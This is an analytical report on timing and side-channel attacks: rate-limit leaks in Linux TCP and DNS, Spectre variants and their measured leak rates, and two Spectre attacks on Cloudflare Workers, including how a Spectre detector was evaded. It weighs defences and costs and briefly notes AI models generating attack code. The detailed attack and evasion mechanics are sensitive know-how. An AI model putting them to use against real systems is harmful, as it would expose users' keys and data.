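A rate limit does almost nothing against attacks that need very few tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average, which is 10,000 for the timing part of regreSSHion but only one for an exploit that works every time. A limit strict enough to delay that one try would also shut out legitimate users. Better engineering can reduce the number of tries an attack needs, as it did when Qualys cut the expected time on its first system from about a month to a week. Qualys also suggested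 in its advisory that deep learning might predict the right moment more accurately.

An attacker can do much of this engineering without being slowed by the target's rate limit, by downloading open-source software such as OpenSSH, searching it for flaws and practising an exploit on private copies. Only the final attack is subject to the limit. A more capable AI would benefit most from this, since it could do nearly all the skilled work before sending the target anything.

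Most caps cannot be set below what legitimate users need. OpenSSH warned operators that its penalties might affect people who share an address, such as those in an office behind one router. As another workaround, Qualys suggested that operators who could not install the update switch off the time limit on logins. This removed the dangerous interruption, but it let anyone lock out all legitimate users by opening connections and never logging in.

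### Shared limits that leak information

A rate limit shared by several users can also create a side channel. When one user uses part of the allowance, the others can notice that less remains. *Off-Path TCP Exploits* (Cao, Qian and colleagues, 2016) describes a serious case in Linux.

TCP is the protocol that carries most web pages and remote logins. It numbers the data in each connection, and a receiver ignores packets whose numbers fall outside the range it expects. Someone who can forge packets but can't see the connection therefore has to guess the numbers. A revision of the standard made this harder by having the receiver respond to certain suspicious packets by sending the real partner a challenge, which is a request for confirmation. The revision also recommended limiting the number of challenges to save resources. From 2012, Linux capped them at 100 a second for all of a machine's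 connections combined.

Cao and colleagues used the shared cap to test guesses about a connection between two other machines:

1. The attacker sends the server a forged packet containing a guess about the connection, such as whether it exists or which numbers it is using.
2. If the guess is right, the server sends one challenge to its real partner and has 99 left for that second. A wrong guess leaves all 100.
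3. The attacker uses up the remaining challenges on a connection of its own and counts them. Receiving 99 means that the guess was right.

The attacker never sees the other connection, but learns about it from the missing challenge. In the experiments, finding out whether two machines were communicating took about 10 seconds. A full attack took 40 to 60 seconds on average and succeeded 88% to 97% of the time. In one test, the team tried to insert a fake registration form into a news website's page on a laboratory computer and succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. Encryption prevents this kind of insertion, but the attacker can still cut the connection. *Investigation of the 2016 Linux TCP Stack Vulnerability* estimated that about half of the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. Windows and macOS were not vulnerable because they had not adopted the cap.

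There were two possible repairs, which change different terms in the sampling formula. Dumazet (2016), a Google engineer, made the number of challenges vary at random from one second to the next. This increases the noise, s, so the attacker needs more measurements. Cao replied that the attack had become much harder but was still possible with enough bandwidth. The other repair gives every connection its own count. One connection then has no effect on another's allowance, so D is zero and extra measurements don't help. A later patch, *tcp* (Dumazet, 2022), turned the shared cap off by default and kept the separate limits. The disadvantage is that the total number of challenges can grow with the number of connections, though Cao and colleagues saw no evidence that this would cause trouble.

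In *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded* (2020), Man, Qian and colleagues reported a similar leak and called the attack that uses it SAD DNS. The domain name system, or DNS, translates a website's name into the numerical address of a machine. A server called a resolver looks up these addresses for many users and stores the answers, so an attacker who makes it store a false answer may send all of them to the wrong machine. The forged answer has to carry the right 16-bit transaction number, which has 65,536 possible values, and reach the right one of the resolver's 65,536 ports, or numbered entry points. An attacker who has to guess both at once faces about 4.3 billion combinations. One who can find the port first needs at most 131,072 guesses in total, 65,536 for each number.

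The leak came from the error messages that a machine usually sends back when it receives a packet for a closed port. Linux set a single limit on these messages for the whole machine. An attacker could send packets to a batch of ports from a false address, then send one more from its own address to see whether the limit had been reached. If it hadn't, at least one of the ports was open.

Linux also capped error messages at one a second for each address, which should have made this search very slow. But it checked the shared cap first, because that took less computing time, so messages blocked by the per-address cap still counted towards the shared one. The attacker could therefore test about 1,000 ports a second and cover all of them in little more than a minute.

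The attack exploited another rate limit to gain time. Many name servers, which hold the true answers, limit how many replies they send to one address so that attackers can't use them to flood a victim with traffic. But someone who sends enough queries that appear to come from the resolver can use up its allowance, so the true answer may not arrive before the false one. Man and colleagues judged about 18% of the domains they tested vulnerable to this trick. They also found that 12 of 14 popular DNS services had the leak that revealed the port.

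The main fix was again to add randomness. ISC, which maintains the widely used DNS program BIND, recommended in *SAD DNS* that the cap on error messages be made unpredictable. According to Packet Storm's *DNS Cache Poisoning Is Back From The Dead*, Linux developers made the cap vary at random between 500 and 2,000 a second. A year later, The Hacker News' *DNS Cache Poisoning Attacks* (2021) reported a new attack that used limited space in a table instead of a limited rate. The problem therefore extends to any limited resource that an attacker and a victim share, if the attacker can tell how much is left.

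### Proven bounds on leakage

The sampling formula gives the effort required for one method of attack, and a better method might require less. Some researchers have instead designed systems with a provable limit on how much information leaks, whatever method the attacker uses. The proofs rely on the fact that an observation with at most N possible outcomes reveals at most log₂ N bits.

Köpf and Dürmuth used this fact in 2009 to protect programs that use secret keys. In their method, the program delays each response until the next of a few fixed times, so an attacker sees only which of those times it took. The program also blinds each input, which means mixing in a fresh random value before using the key. Blinding prevents the attacker from choosing inputs that expose particular parts of the key. It also makes the order of the responses uninformative, so only the number of responses at each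 fixed time matters. With b fixed times and n responses, there are at most (n + 1)ᵇ possible sets of counts, so the leakage is at most b log₂(n + 1) bits.

With five fixed response times, the 55 million measurements from the earlier example could reveal at most 129 bits of a 256-bit key. The attacker would still face about 2¹²⁷ possibilities, far too many to test. A hundred times as many measurements would raise the maximum only to 162 bits. By contrast, under an ordinary rate limit, the attacker can read twice as many bits in twice the time. Fixed response times work only for calculations that allow blinding, and coarser times make the program slower.

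*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a wrapper that treats a program as a black box and releases its outputs on a schedule. An attacker learns something new from the timing only when an output misses its scheduled time, and the wrapper then switches to a slower schedule.

A simple version doubles the interval after every miss. Over a period of T starting intervals, there can be only about log₂ T misses before the interval exceeds the period. Each miss can happen at no more than T different moments, so it reveals at most about log₂ T bits, and the total is at most about (log₂ T)². If the first interval is one millisecond, this comes to about 700 bits in a day and about 880 in ten days. A day's limit would still allow a 256-bit key to leak, so a system that protects one would need a stricter schedule. Askarov and colleagues showed that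 such wrappers can meet any chosen limit on leakage, with some loss of performance. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, points out that without a wrapper, the timing of a system's outputs can in principle carry an unlimited amount of information.

Both guarantees cover only the timing of outputs that pass through the protection. An attacker whose code runs on the same processor may be able to measure the cache directly, as in Spectre. An attacker whose exploit takes over the program doesn't need timing and can send the key out as ordinary data.

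## Laboratory measurements of Spectre and related attacks

An output schedule doesn't hinder an attacker whose code runs on the same processor as the secret. Spectre began as this kind of attack, and researchers have since measured how fast it leaks data when launched from web pages and across networks.

### On the same machine

Kocher and colleagues wrote one version of the attack in C and ran it on an Intel laptop processor, timing memory reads with the processor's cycle counter. The unoptimised program read about 10 kilobytes a second with an error rate below 0.01%. At that speed, copying a 256-bit key takes about three milliseconds. Searching 16 gigabytes of memory for the key would take more than two weeks, so an attacker on the same machine may spend far longer finding a secret than copying it.

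Another version, written in JavaScript, let a web page read private memory from the Chrome process it was running in. Chrome had already made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the team built its own timer. A second thread kept changing a number in shared memory, and the attack used that number to measure time. A further version read kernel memory using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel.

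All these attacks are examples of variant 1, in which the processor wrongly guesses the result of a test. In variant 2, it wrongly guesses where a jump leads. Programs often jump to an address they compute as they run, and the processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps. An attacker who trains this prediction can make the victim speculatively run any code in its memory that leaks data. In variant 4, the processor wrongly guesses that a read doesn't depend on a recent write, so it uses out-of-date data. A defence against one variant often doesn't stop the others.

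### Across a network

*NetSpectre* (2018) describes an attack that works by sending requests to the target and timing the replies, without running any of the attacker's code there. The target's software has to contain two suitable pieces of code. When the processor runs ahead on a wrong guess, the first piece changes the processor's hidden state according to a secret bit. The second answers slightly faster or slower depending on that state. Before each measurement, the attacker has to reset the state, which in the cache version means removing a specific value from the cache. Downloading a 590-kilobyte file from the target removed it at least 99% of the time.

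On a local network, the delay of each reply typically differed from the average by 15.6 microseconds, hundreds of times the timing difference the attacker was trying to detect. The team therefore took a million measurements per bit. Each byte took 30 minutes on average, or roughly 4 minutes a bit, hence the commonly cited rate of 15 bits an hour.

A faster version, which took 8 minutes a byte, timed the processor's unit for 256-bit numbers instead of the cache. To save power, the processor switches off half of this unit after about a millisecond without use. An instruction that needed the switched-off half took 366 cycles longer on average, compared with only 160 for a read that missed the cache. Resetting the state was also easier, because the attacker only had to wait.

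The team then repeated the attack between two virtual machines in the same region of Google's cloud, where the delays varied about 3.4 times as much. By the sampling formula, the attack should need about eleven times as many measurements. The team took twenty times as many, 20 million per bit, and read bytes without errors. Each byte took 8 hours through the cache, so a 256-bit key would take about eleven days. Through the power-saving unit, each byte took 3 hours and a key would take about four days.

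A rate limit would be very effective here. The cloud attack through the cache made more than 5,000 measurements a second, so a cap of 100 a second would lengthen it from eleven days to more than a year and a half. *NetSpectre* notes that flood protection would easily detect thousands of identical packets from one source, but that an attacker can slow down enough to avoid triggering it. The paper also suggests adding random delays to the replies. It says either measure might work in practice but warns against assuming that current thresholds will remain sufficient, since attacks improve.

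The team also used the attack to defeat ASLR, which hides a program's position in memory. That position is a much shorter secret than a key. There were about a billion possibilities, but each test could rule out half of those that remained, so 30 tests were enough. Each test took many measurements, and the whole process took about two hours on the local network. Even with a cap of 100 measurements a second, it would take three or four days, after which an attacker could use another exploit that ASLR would otherwise have blocked.

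The target is the weakest part of the evidence, because the team wrote the victim program and included both pieces of code the attack needs. The team considered such code common in network software, but the measured rates apply only where an attacker can find a suitable pair in a program that accepts their requests.

### In the browser

Web browsers constantly run untrusted code, so their makers responded quickly to Spectre, partly by making the clock even coarser. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), who worked at Google on the defences of Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, explained in *Spectre is here to stay* why this could not be enough.

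Suppose a fast read and a slow read differ by nine cycles, or 3 nanoseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor, and the clock ticks once every 1,000 nanoseconds. The attacker can repeat the operation about 334 times, making every repetition fast if the secret bit is 1 and slow if it is 0. The two possible totals then differ by more than one tick, so a single clock reading reveals the bit. With a clock that ticks every millisecond, the attacker needs about 333,000 repetitions.

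The same argument covers a clock with added noise. Mcilroy and colleagues assume that the clock can be wrong at any moment, but never by more than a fixed amount. A clock without such a limit would soon be useless for telling the time. The attacker repeats the operation until the total timing difference exceeds that amount.

A processor might stop an attacker from using an optimisation repeatedly by disabling it after a while. But an optimisation that saves time only for the first few uses barely speeds up a long program. The processor also can't hide the saved time by waiting later, because that would cancel the benefit. A coarse or noisy clock therefore lowers the leakage rate but doesn't bring it to zero. In their tests, Mcilroy and colleagues leaked more than 10 bytes a second from JavaScript with a coarse clock, and more than 1,000 a second from C++ with a precise clock at 99.99% accuracy.

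Two years later, Röttger and Janc (2021), also at Google, published a much faster browser attack. Earlier amplification methods read the secret many times, which works badly if the leak succeeds only some of the time. The new method read it once, then exploited the rule many caches use to decide what to discard, so that one difference in the cache caused many more. It leaked 1 kilobyte a second in Chrome 88 on an Intel processor and worked on several other processors, including Apple's M1, without major changes.

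Röttger and Janc also built versions of the attack for different clocks. With a clock precise to 5 microseconds, the attack leaked 8 kilobytes a second but was less stable. With clocks precise only to 1 millisecond or worse, it leaked 60 bytes a second. A clock 200 times coarser therefore reduced the rate by a factor of about 130, though the two programs may have differed in other ways too. At the slower rate, copying a gigabyte would take six months instead of 35 hours, but stealing a 256-bit key would still take only half a second, compared with 4 milliseconds at the faster rate.

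### Processors with current defences

Chip makers have since added hardware defences, but researchers have kept finding ways round them. Intel's main protection against variant 2 stops low-privilege code from influencing the predictions the kernel uses. In 2025, heise online's *Black Hat* reported an attack that could remove this protection completely by exploiting a race condition, an error that appears only when two events happen in a particular order.

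In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented TONTOU, an attack on the gap between cleaning the predictor and using it. Intel's defence cleans or isolates the predictor when a program enters the kernel, and AMD's does so just before each return instruction in the kernel. According to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack that can slip past Intel*, AMD's gap is only two instructions long and typically lasts tens of nanoseconds. But Linux lets any user set very precise timers, and the attack uses them to schedule many interruptions. When one falls in the gap, the code that handles it fills the predictor with misleading entries again.

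Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* reports that, on an AMD desktop processor with all of Linux's default protections against Spectre variant 2, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with 91.97% accuracy. If that accuracy is per byte and the errors are independent, a single reading of a 32-byte key has a 7% chance of being entirely right. Reading the key five times and taking a majority vote on each byte would raise this to about 86% and take half a minute.

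The complete attack defeated KASLR in all ten attempts and found the file of password hashes in five. A successful run took 18 minutes on average. The gap also existed on the other three processors tested, two of them from Intel, but the team built a complete attack for only one of the four. AMD's defence has since been patched in the Linux kernel. Intel paid the researchers a reward but planned no further protection, arguing that a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

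Another attack, Branch Target Reuse, followed in September 2026. Browsers and the Linux kernel often translate a program into machine code while it runs, then delete that code and reuse the memory. The processor may still store the destination of a jump in the deleted code. If it uses that destination after new code has filled the memory, it can start in the middle of an instruction and read the bytes as different instructions, which an attacker can prepare in advance. Researchers in Amsterdam and Pisa used this to extract the hash of a Linux administrator's password on Intel processors.

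Press accounts disagree about how fast the attack leaks data. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.4 and 5.7 kilobytes a second on two Intel designs, while Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives about 8 bytes a second. TechRadar also quotes The Register describing the rate as slow, which fits the lower figure better, but the figures may refer to different parts of the attack. Either rate is fast enough to leak a password hash. Linux now clears the relevant predictions before it reuses the memory. The researchers also demonstrated the technique in Firefox but did not build a full browser attack.

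SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that newer processors from two makers, which use the open RISC-V instruction set, were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. On one processor, researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes a second. Software defences written for Intel, AMD and ARM processors could not be used on these chips unchanged.

The last column of the table is calculated from each leakage rate and excludes the time needed to find the key and to repeat inaccurate readings.

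| Attack | Attacker's position | Clock | Leakage rate | Reported accuracy | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Spectre, 2018 | Same machine | Cycle counter | 10 KB/s | Over 99.99% | 3 milliseconds |
| Google's C++ test, 2019 | Same machine | Cycle counter | Over 1 KB/s | 99.99% | 0.03 seconds |
| Google's JavaScript test, 2019 | JavaScript engine | Coarse | Over 10 B/s | – | 3 seconds |
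| Google's browser attack, 2021 | Web page | 5 microseconds | 8 KB/s | Less stable | 4 milliseconds |
| Same, published version | Web page | No precise clock | 1 KB/s | – | 0.03 seconds |
| Same, slow version | Web page | 1 millisecond or worse | 60 B/s | – | 0.5 seconds |
| NetSpectre, cache, 2018 | Local network | Reply times | 1 byte in 30 minutes | Reliable | 16 hours |
| NetSpectre, power saving | Local network | Reply times | 1 byte in 8 minutes | Reliable | 4 hours |
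| NetSpectre, cache | Same cloud region | Reply times | 1 byte in 8 hours | No errors | 11 days |
| NetSpectre, power saving | Same cloud region | Reply times | 1 byte in 3 hours | No errors | 4 days |
| RISC-V processor, 2026 | Same machine | – | 338 B/s | – | 0.1 seconds |
| TONTOU, 2026 | Same machine | – | 5.47 B/s | 91.97% | 6 seconds |
| Branch Target Reuse, 2026 | Same machine | – | 8 B/s or about 5.5 KB/s | – | 4 seconds or 6 milliseconds |

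The attacker's position matters far more than the processor's age. Years of defences have made local attacks harder to build. TONTOU leaks data almost 2,000 times more slowly than the original Spectre attack, but it would still copy a key in seconds.

### AI models as authors of processor attacks

Specialists built all of these attacks. The best evidence that an AI could do some of the same work comes from *uGen* (2026), which tested language models on writing programs that demonstrate known cache and Spectre attacks. Models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families often got essential steps wrong or put them in the wrong place. The paper then presents a system that gives the models the missing knowledge and divides the work among several AI agents. Its success rate on Spectre variant 1 was as high as 100%, with a Claude model. The system is intended for defenders testing their own processors,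 but attackers could use the same skill.

Discovering a new attack is harder. Processor makers keep their designs secret, so researchers must infer the hidden state from outside. Mcilroy and colleagues listed this among the main open problems in 2019. *ProcReverser* (2026) applies a group of AI agents to this problem. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) uses language models to look for side channels, which according to the paper had not been studied systematically before.

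Automated search does not always need a language model. *μRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to look for Spectre-type flaws. It also describes an earlier tool that found a previously unknown attack on Intel processors by randomly changing known ones. This kind of random search stays close to what people already know, and an AI that understood processors might search more widely. But no language model is publicly known to have discovered, unaided, a family of attacks as new as Spectre was in 2018.

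### What the defences stop and what they cost

Coarse clocks were easy to introduce, and Chrome adopted them early. The change mainly hurt web developers, who lost precise timing and, on most sites, the shared memory that attackers had used to build their own clocks. The browser measurements show that coarse clocks protect large amounts of data much better than they protect keys.

A speculation fence is an instruction that makes the processor wait for earlier results before continuing. A fence after every branch blocks the usual form of variant 1. When Mcilroy and colleagues added these fences to V8, a standard set of JavaScript programs took 2.8 times as long to run, and some of the programs took up to five times as long. Fences do little against variant 2, because an attacker who can redirect a jump can skip them. Blocking variant 4 could require a fence before every vulnerable memory read.

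Developers can reduce the slowdown by adding fences only where a tool finds dangerous code, but Kocher and colleagues note that Microsoft's compiler missed many vulnerable patterns this way. Even well-placed fences may not prevent leaks. In the *NetSpectre* experiments, fences did not stop the processor from powering up its idle 256-bit unit, which is all the faster attack needs.

Speculative load hardening lets the processor keep running ahead but stops it from fetching secrets on a wrong path. The program uses arithmetic, rather than a branch, to check whether it is on the correct path and, if it isn't, to replace the address of each memory read with zero. V8's version slowed the same set of programs by 19%, or 10% if it protected only access to lists. Mcilroy and colleagues sketched a proof that it blocks variant 1 in their simplified model of a processor, and *FSLH* (2025) develops a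 more flexible form with machine-checked proofs.

These proofs don't cover variant 2 or variant 4, and they hold only if the protective arithmetic stays in the program. It may not, because it has no effect in normal operation and looks unnecessary. A V8 engineer once added an optimisation that accidentally removed the protection.

Variant 2 needs other defences, such as the retpoline, a sequence of instructions that replaces the jump so that the processor can't follow a prediction an attacker has planted. Applying it to every such jump made V8 take about 1.5 times as long. Kocher and colleagues put the slowdown from the chip makers' own controls at anywhere from a few per cent to a factor of four or more. Mcilroy and colleagues found no satisfactory software defence against variant 4. They concluded that they would have to redesign much of V8 and audit the rest without being sure of success.

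Chrome therefore moved to site isolation, which puts each website in a separate process. A malicious page can still carry out a Spectre attack, but it finds only its own site's data in its process. This protection depends much less on attacks being slow, because other sites' data isn't there to read. Separate processes use more memory, and websites may have to change how they load images and scripts, because these can bring sensitive data into another site's process. For this reason, Röttger and Janc urged developers to switch on additional protections. Isolation also relies on the processor and kernel to keep processes apart, and some Spectre attacks can read data across processes despite this separation.

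Individual patches have a mixed record. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues sorted the known attacks by cause in 2018 and looked for gaps in the classification. They found seven new attacks and showed that some older ones still worked on systems whose patches should have stopped them.

### From the laboratory to a real target

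Apart from NetSpectre, all these experiments began with the attacker's code already on the right machine. For a browser attack, this is easy to arrange, because the victim only has to open a web page. In a cloud, the attacker's code has to run on the same server as the target, out of perhaps many thousands. Even that may not be enough, since Canella and colleagues note that separate processor cores do not share the branch predictors that Spectre exploits. An intruder who has already taken over an ordinary account is in a better position, and could use an attack like TONTOU to look for an administrator's password, though a password hash would still need cracking.

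Production systems are also noisier than most laboratories. Schwarzl and Pedersen list other activity on the shared hardware, interruptions, and switches between programs among the obstacles to attacking a live service. However, a moderate artificial load slightly improved the NetSpectre attack, probably because it helped push data out of the cache. This result may not carry over to production systems, because a test load is more regular than the work of thousands of customers.

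It is harder to judge from a leakage rate whether attackers would bother with these attacks. *NetSpectre* argues that skilled groups often stay in a network for months, long enough to read a key even at one bit an hour. But such a group may find a stored password instead, as Volt Typhoon probably did. Someone who can already run code on a Linux machine may also prefer an ordinary kernel flaw, which can give control of the whole system. As with Rowhammer, an AI that can supply plenty of expert labour might choose differently, but it would not shorten the eleven days in the cloud test unless it also found a better way to measure.

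## Spectre attacks on a live cloud service

Better ways to measure appeared, and their effect is clearest on Cloudflare Workers because researchers attacked that service twice. In 2021 they estimated that a Spectre attack could leak 120 bits an hour there, eight times the 15 bits an hour of the basic *NetSpectre* attack. An attack published in August 2026 read up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the 2021 estimate, and got more than 99% of the bits right. Cloudflare engineers took part in both studies. They knew the system better than most attackers would, but had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

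### Why customers share a process

Cloudflare did not follow Chrome in using separate processes, mainly because of the overhead. Cloudflare's *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020) explains that every customer's program has to be ready to run in all of the company's locations, some of which have room for only a few machines. Each machine therefore holds thousands of programs, and a single processor core may switch between thousands of them in a second. Many need less than a millisecond per request. Using separate processes could easily have taken ten times as much processor time.

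The programs therefore run together in one process, and V8 keeps them apart by checking that each one uses only its own memory. Spectre bypasses this kind of check, so a speculative read can reach other customers' data.

Cloudflare's engineers argued in 2020 that nobody had a complete fix for Spectre, even with separate virtual machines. They aimed to make the attack too slow to matter, reasoning that each slowdown makes further slowdowns practical. The service restricted an attacker in several ways:

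- Customers could upload only JavaScript or WebAssembly, a portable format that V8 translates. Their programs could not directly use the processor's instructions for clearing the cache or reading a precise clock.
- The clock stood still while a program was computing.
- A program could not run several threads or share memory with another program, which ruled out the home-made timer that Kocher and colleagues had used.
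- Each run had a cap on processor time and another on subrequests, the requests a program sends to other servers.

The remaining gap was the network. A program has to communicate to be useful, which lets it get the time from a server elsewhere. Cloudflare acknowledged this from the start.

### The 2021 estimate

Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Process Isolation*, built an attack that used such a server as its clock. The attacking program sent the server a message, attacked one bit of the secret and sent a second message, and the server measured the time between the two. To make the timing difference large enough, the program repeated the speculative read 250,000 times, clearing the cache each time by going through a large block of memory. Each bit took about 30 seconds, a rate of about 120 bits an hour.

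This was a best case for the attacker. The team ran a copy of Cloudflare's software on its own computer, with the timing server on the same machine, and switched off one of V8's protections against Spectre. It also assumed that the attacker knew where the secret was and that every speculative read worked, although only 54% did in its tests. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), a blog post about the same research, adds that the test machine had no other work, whereas a real one would handle hundreds or thousands of requests at once. Cloudflare also restarted its processes at least once a week, so the contents of memory would probably change before an attacker found anything useful.

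On the live service, the caps would have stopped the attack. A run could use 50 milliseconds of processor time and 50 subrequests, but even a single measurement without amplification took 118 milliseconds. The two caps also reinforced each other, since amplifying a thousandfold cut the requests needed for each bit from 250,000 to 250 but doubled the time each measurement took. However, Cloudflare was considering higher caps, and by the time of the second study a run could use 30 seconds of processor time and 1,000 subrequests, far more than most of these measurements needed.

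### Moving suspicious programs

Because the caps might rise, the team also designed a defence, Dynamic Process Isolation, which gives a program its own process only if it behaves like a Spectre attack. Processors count events such as branches and cache misses. A Spectre attack runs a great many branches in a small piece of code and moves around less code than an ordinary program does, so the detector divides the number of branches by the number of times the processor had to look up where the program's code was stored, and treats a high score as suspicious.

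The detector wrongly flagged 0.61% of programs with the threshold at 4,096 branches per lookup, and 21% at 1,024. A false alarm does little harm, because the program moves to a separate process and keeps running, only less efficiently. In a test with typical light programs, separate processes used eight times as much processor time, but this hardly matters if fewer than 1% of programs have to move. The detection itself slowed the service by about 2%.

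The detector caught the team's own attack, 13 published examples of Spectre, and the browser attack by Röttger and Janc. Schwarzl and colleagues concluded that the detector gave statistically the same security as running every program in its own process.

The team had also tried to evade detection. An attacker could lower the score by amplifying less, but the leakage rate then fell to one bit an hour. Each bit also needed about 25,000 requests, so the team added a rule that sent a program's requests to a different machine after 10,000. The team also tried running extra code between the speculative reads to increase the number of lookups. This worked in a native program, but in JavaScript the extra code made the program so large that V8 stopped optimising it, and the attack failed.

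### Twelve bits a second

*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attempt, made in 2024 and early 2025. This time the team attacked the live service with all its defences running.

The team improved amplification the most, using the cache's replacement rule as Röttger and Janc had done in the browser. A processor's fastest cache consists of many small sets, each holding up to eight items on these machines. When a set is full, the processor has to discard an item before it can store a new one. Tracking exactly which item has gone unused the longest would take too much work, so the processor keeps a rough record and follows a simple rule to choose which item to discard.

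Because the rule is predictable, an attacker can read a group of items in an order that reveals whether the secret bit has left one extra item in the set. All the reads are fast if everything fits, but an extra item makes the items keep pushing one another out, so many of the reads are slow. The 2021 attack had to repeat the speculative read to produce each delay.

On a busy server, other work interrupts the program and disturbs the cache. Before an interruption, the replacement method alone produced a timing difference of only about 400 microseconds between a 0 and a 1, while readings from a remote clock could vary by a few milliseconds. The team therefore repeated the whole sequence and added up the delays. An interrupted round adds the same time whether the bit is 0 or 1, so it slows the attack without causing an error. Over 28 hours, the median difference was 1.17 milliseconds, several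 hundred thousand times the initial few nanoseconds.

With a signal this large, 5 to 40 measurements per bit were enough, whereas *NetSpectre* needed 20 million in Google's cloud. The sampling formula predicts roughly the same range, 4 to 36, if the noise is between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds.

Clearing the cache also became much faster, because the attack no longer has to go through a large block of memory on every round. Instead, the attacker fills far more memory than the cache can hold and picks a new item at random each time. In Schwarzl and Pedersen's example, with a 256-kilobyte cache and 64 megabytes of data, the chance that a random item is still in the cache is at most 1 in 256.

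The team compared five timing servers as clocks for the attack. None could reliably measure a delay of less than a millisecond in one reading, but all five, including one in Stockholm about 1,200 kilometres from the data centre, could tell a 0 from a 1 after amplification. Cloudflare had removed the precise clock from the attacked product but still supplied one through another product, which lets customers run native programs. The best timing server available to an attacker ran there, on the same machine as the attack.

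The caps on each run were easy to avoid. Cloudflare Workers offers long-lived programs for uses such as chat rooms, and every message to one of these programs renewed its 30 seconds of processor time. The team kept one running for times ranging from five hours to more than 20. Messages to the clock travelled over a connection that stayed open, so they did not count as subrequests. Time spent waiting for replies did not count as processor time.

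The attacker's program also has to share a process with the victim's, which the 2021 team had assumed. According to Schwarzl and Pedersen, this was trivial to achieve, because a request from the attacker's program to the victim's website usually started the victim's program in the same process. In 2020 Cloudflare had described running several processes on each machine so that free customers did not share a process with large companies. By the time of the second study, each machine ran only one process.

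Most of these techniques were already public when the first study came out in October 2021. That team had tried to adapt Röttger and Janc's attack but could not clear the right item from the cache with only a remote clock. A March 2021 blog post by the researcher Dougall Johnson contained the method that later solved this problem. Much of the progress therefore came from combining known techniques and making them reliable. This fits the warning by Schwarzl and colleagues in 2021 that slow attacks often need only more engineering. An AI might speed up such work, though neither study tested this.

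### What the new rate means

To demonstrate the complete attack, the team gave a victim program a web token, which websites use to recognise logged-in users, and read it out bit by bit. They owned both the attacking and victim programs and read no customer data.

The highest rate was 12 bits a second, with 99.16% accuracy. Schwarzl and colleagues measured it at night on one chosen machine with a processor load of 10% to 25%, to get the best possible results. In the afternoon, fewer attempts worked and the timing difference shrank. An attacker could partly avoid this by choosing a data centre where it was night. The team also used internal tools to check some results and to find the address for one test, which an outsider could not have done.

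The factor of 360 therefore compares two best-case figures. The actual improvement is probably larger, because the 2021 figure came from an idle computer and the earlier attack would have failed on the live service.

| Amount of data | 1 bit an hour (2021, avoiding detection) | 120 bits an hour (2021) | 12 bits a second (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 11 days | 2.1 hours | 21 seconds |
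| 1 megabyte | 900 years | 7.6 years | 7.7 days |
| 1 terabyte | 900 million years | 7.6 million years | 21,000 years |

At 99.16% accuracy, a 256-bit key would contain about two wrong bits on average, and a single reading would have about a 12% chance of being fully correct. If the errors are independent, reading the key three times and taking a majority vote on each bit raises that chance to about 95% and takes about a minute.

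Finding the key may take much longer than reading it. An attacker can read about 130 kilobytes a day at the new rate, so reading all 64 megabytes that one program could use in 2021 would take more than a year. The team instead followed pointers, the numbers that tell a program where its data is stored, from its own program's memory to the victim's. V8 also placed the programs' memory regions at regular intervals and kept objects in the same positions from one run to the next, which made useful addresses easier to predict. By then Cloudflare was restarting its machines every day. A restart interrupts the search, but it doesn't change a customer's password, and the attacker keeps what they have already read.

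### Why the detector missed it

Dynamic Process Isolation was running during the attack and failed for two reasons. It moved a program only after its run had ended, and a program that runs for 20 hours can read a lot of data before then. The messages to the clock also hid the attack, because each one made the processor run a lot of networking code, which increased the number of lookups and brought the score below the threshold. The 2021 team had tried to lower the score by adding code to the attacking program. In this attack the extra code was Cloudflare's own, so the attacking program could stay small enough for V8 to optimise.

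Schwarzl and colleagues call both failures fundamental limitations of this way of detecting attacks. That description seems too strong for the first, because a detector can check programs while they run. The second is harder to fix, since the attacker decides how much traffic the program sends. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but a threshold of 1,024 would also flag about one in five innocent programs.

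The detector's designers had assumed that an attack could not read anything useful within a single 30-second run. At 12 bits a second, an attack could read 360 bits in 30 seconds, more than a whole key, although preparing it would use up some of that time. Cloudflare was right that slowdowns can build on one another, but the caps, the restarts and the detector all relied on the attack being slow, so better measurement weakened all three layers at once.

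### What Cloudflare changed

Two of Cloudflare's changes limit what an attacker can read, however good the attacker's clock is. The first is the V8 sandbox. An ordinary 64-bit pointer can refer to anywhere in the process, and the attack depended on one of the few kinds of object in which V8 still stored such pointers. The sandbox replaces them with shorter numbers that give a distance from the start of the program's own region of memory. These numbers are too small to refer to anything more than 8 gigabytes away, so they can't reach beyond the region. Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed on a local copy that their attack no longer worked. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that V8 originally allowed only one sandbox per process, which would have been far too small for thousands of programs. Cloudflare therefore paid for a change that gives each program its own sandbox.

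The second change is memory protection keys. The 2021 team had rejected them as impractical because a processor has at most 16 keys and a process held thousands of programs. Cloudflare later found that programs could share keys and still gain some protection. About 12 keys are available, so if each program gets one at random, the victim's key differs from the attacker's in 11 cases out of 12.

Random keys are a strong defence against an ordinary software flaw. A read with the wrong key stops the attacker's program and alerts Cloudflare, so the attacker may not get a second attempt. A Spectre attacker might, because invalid speculative reads do not cause an error, as Schwarzl and colleagues noted in 2021. An attacker who could get a new random key by starting another program would need about 12 attempts on average, so random keys alone might only slow the attack.

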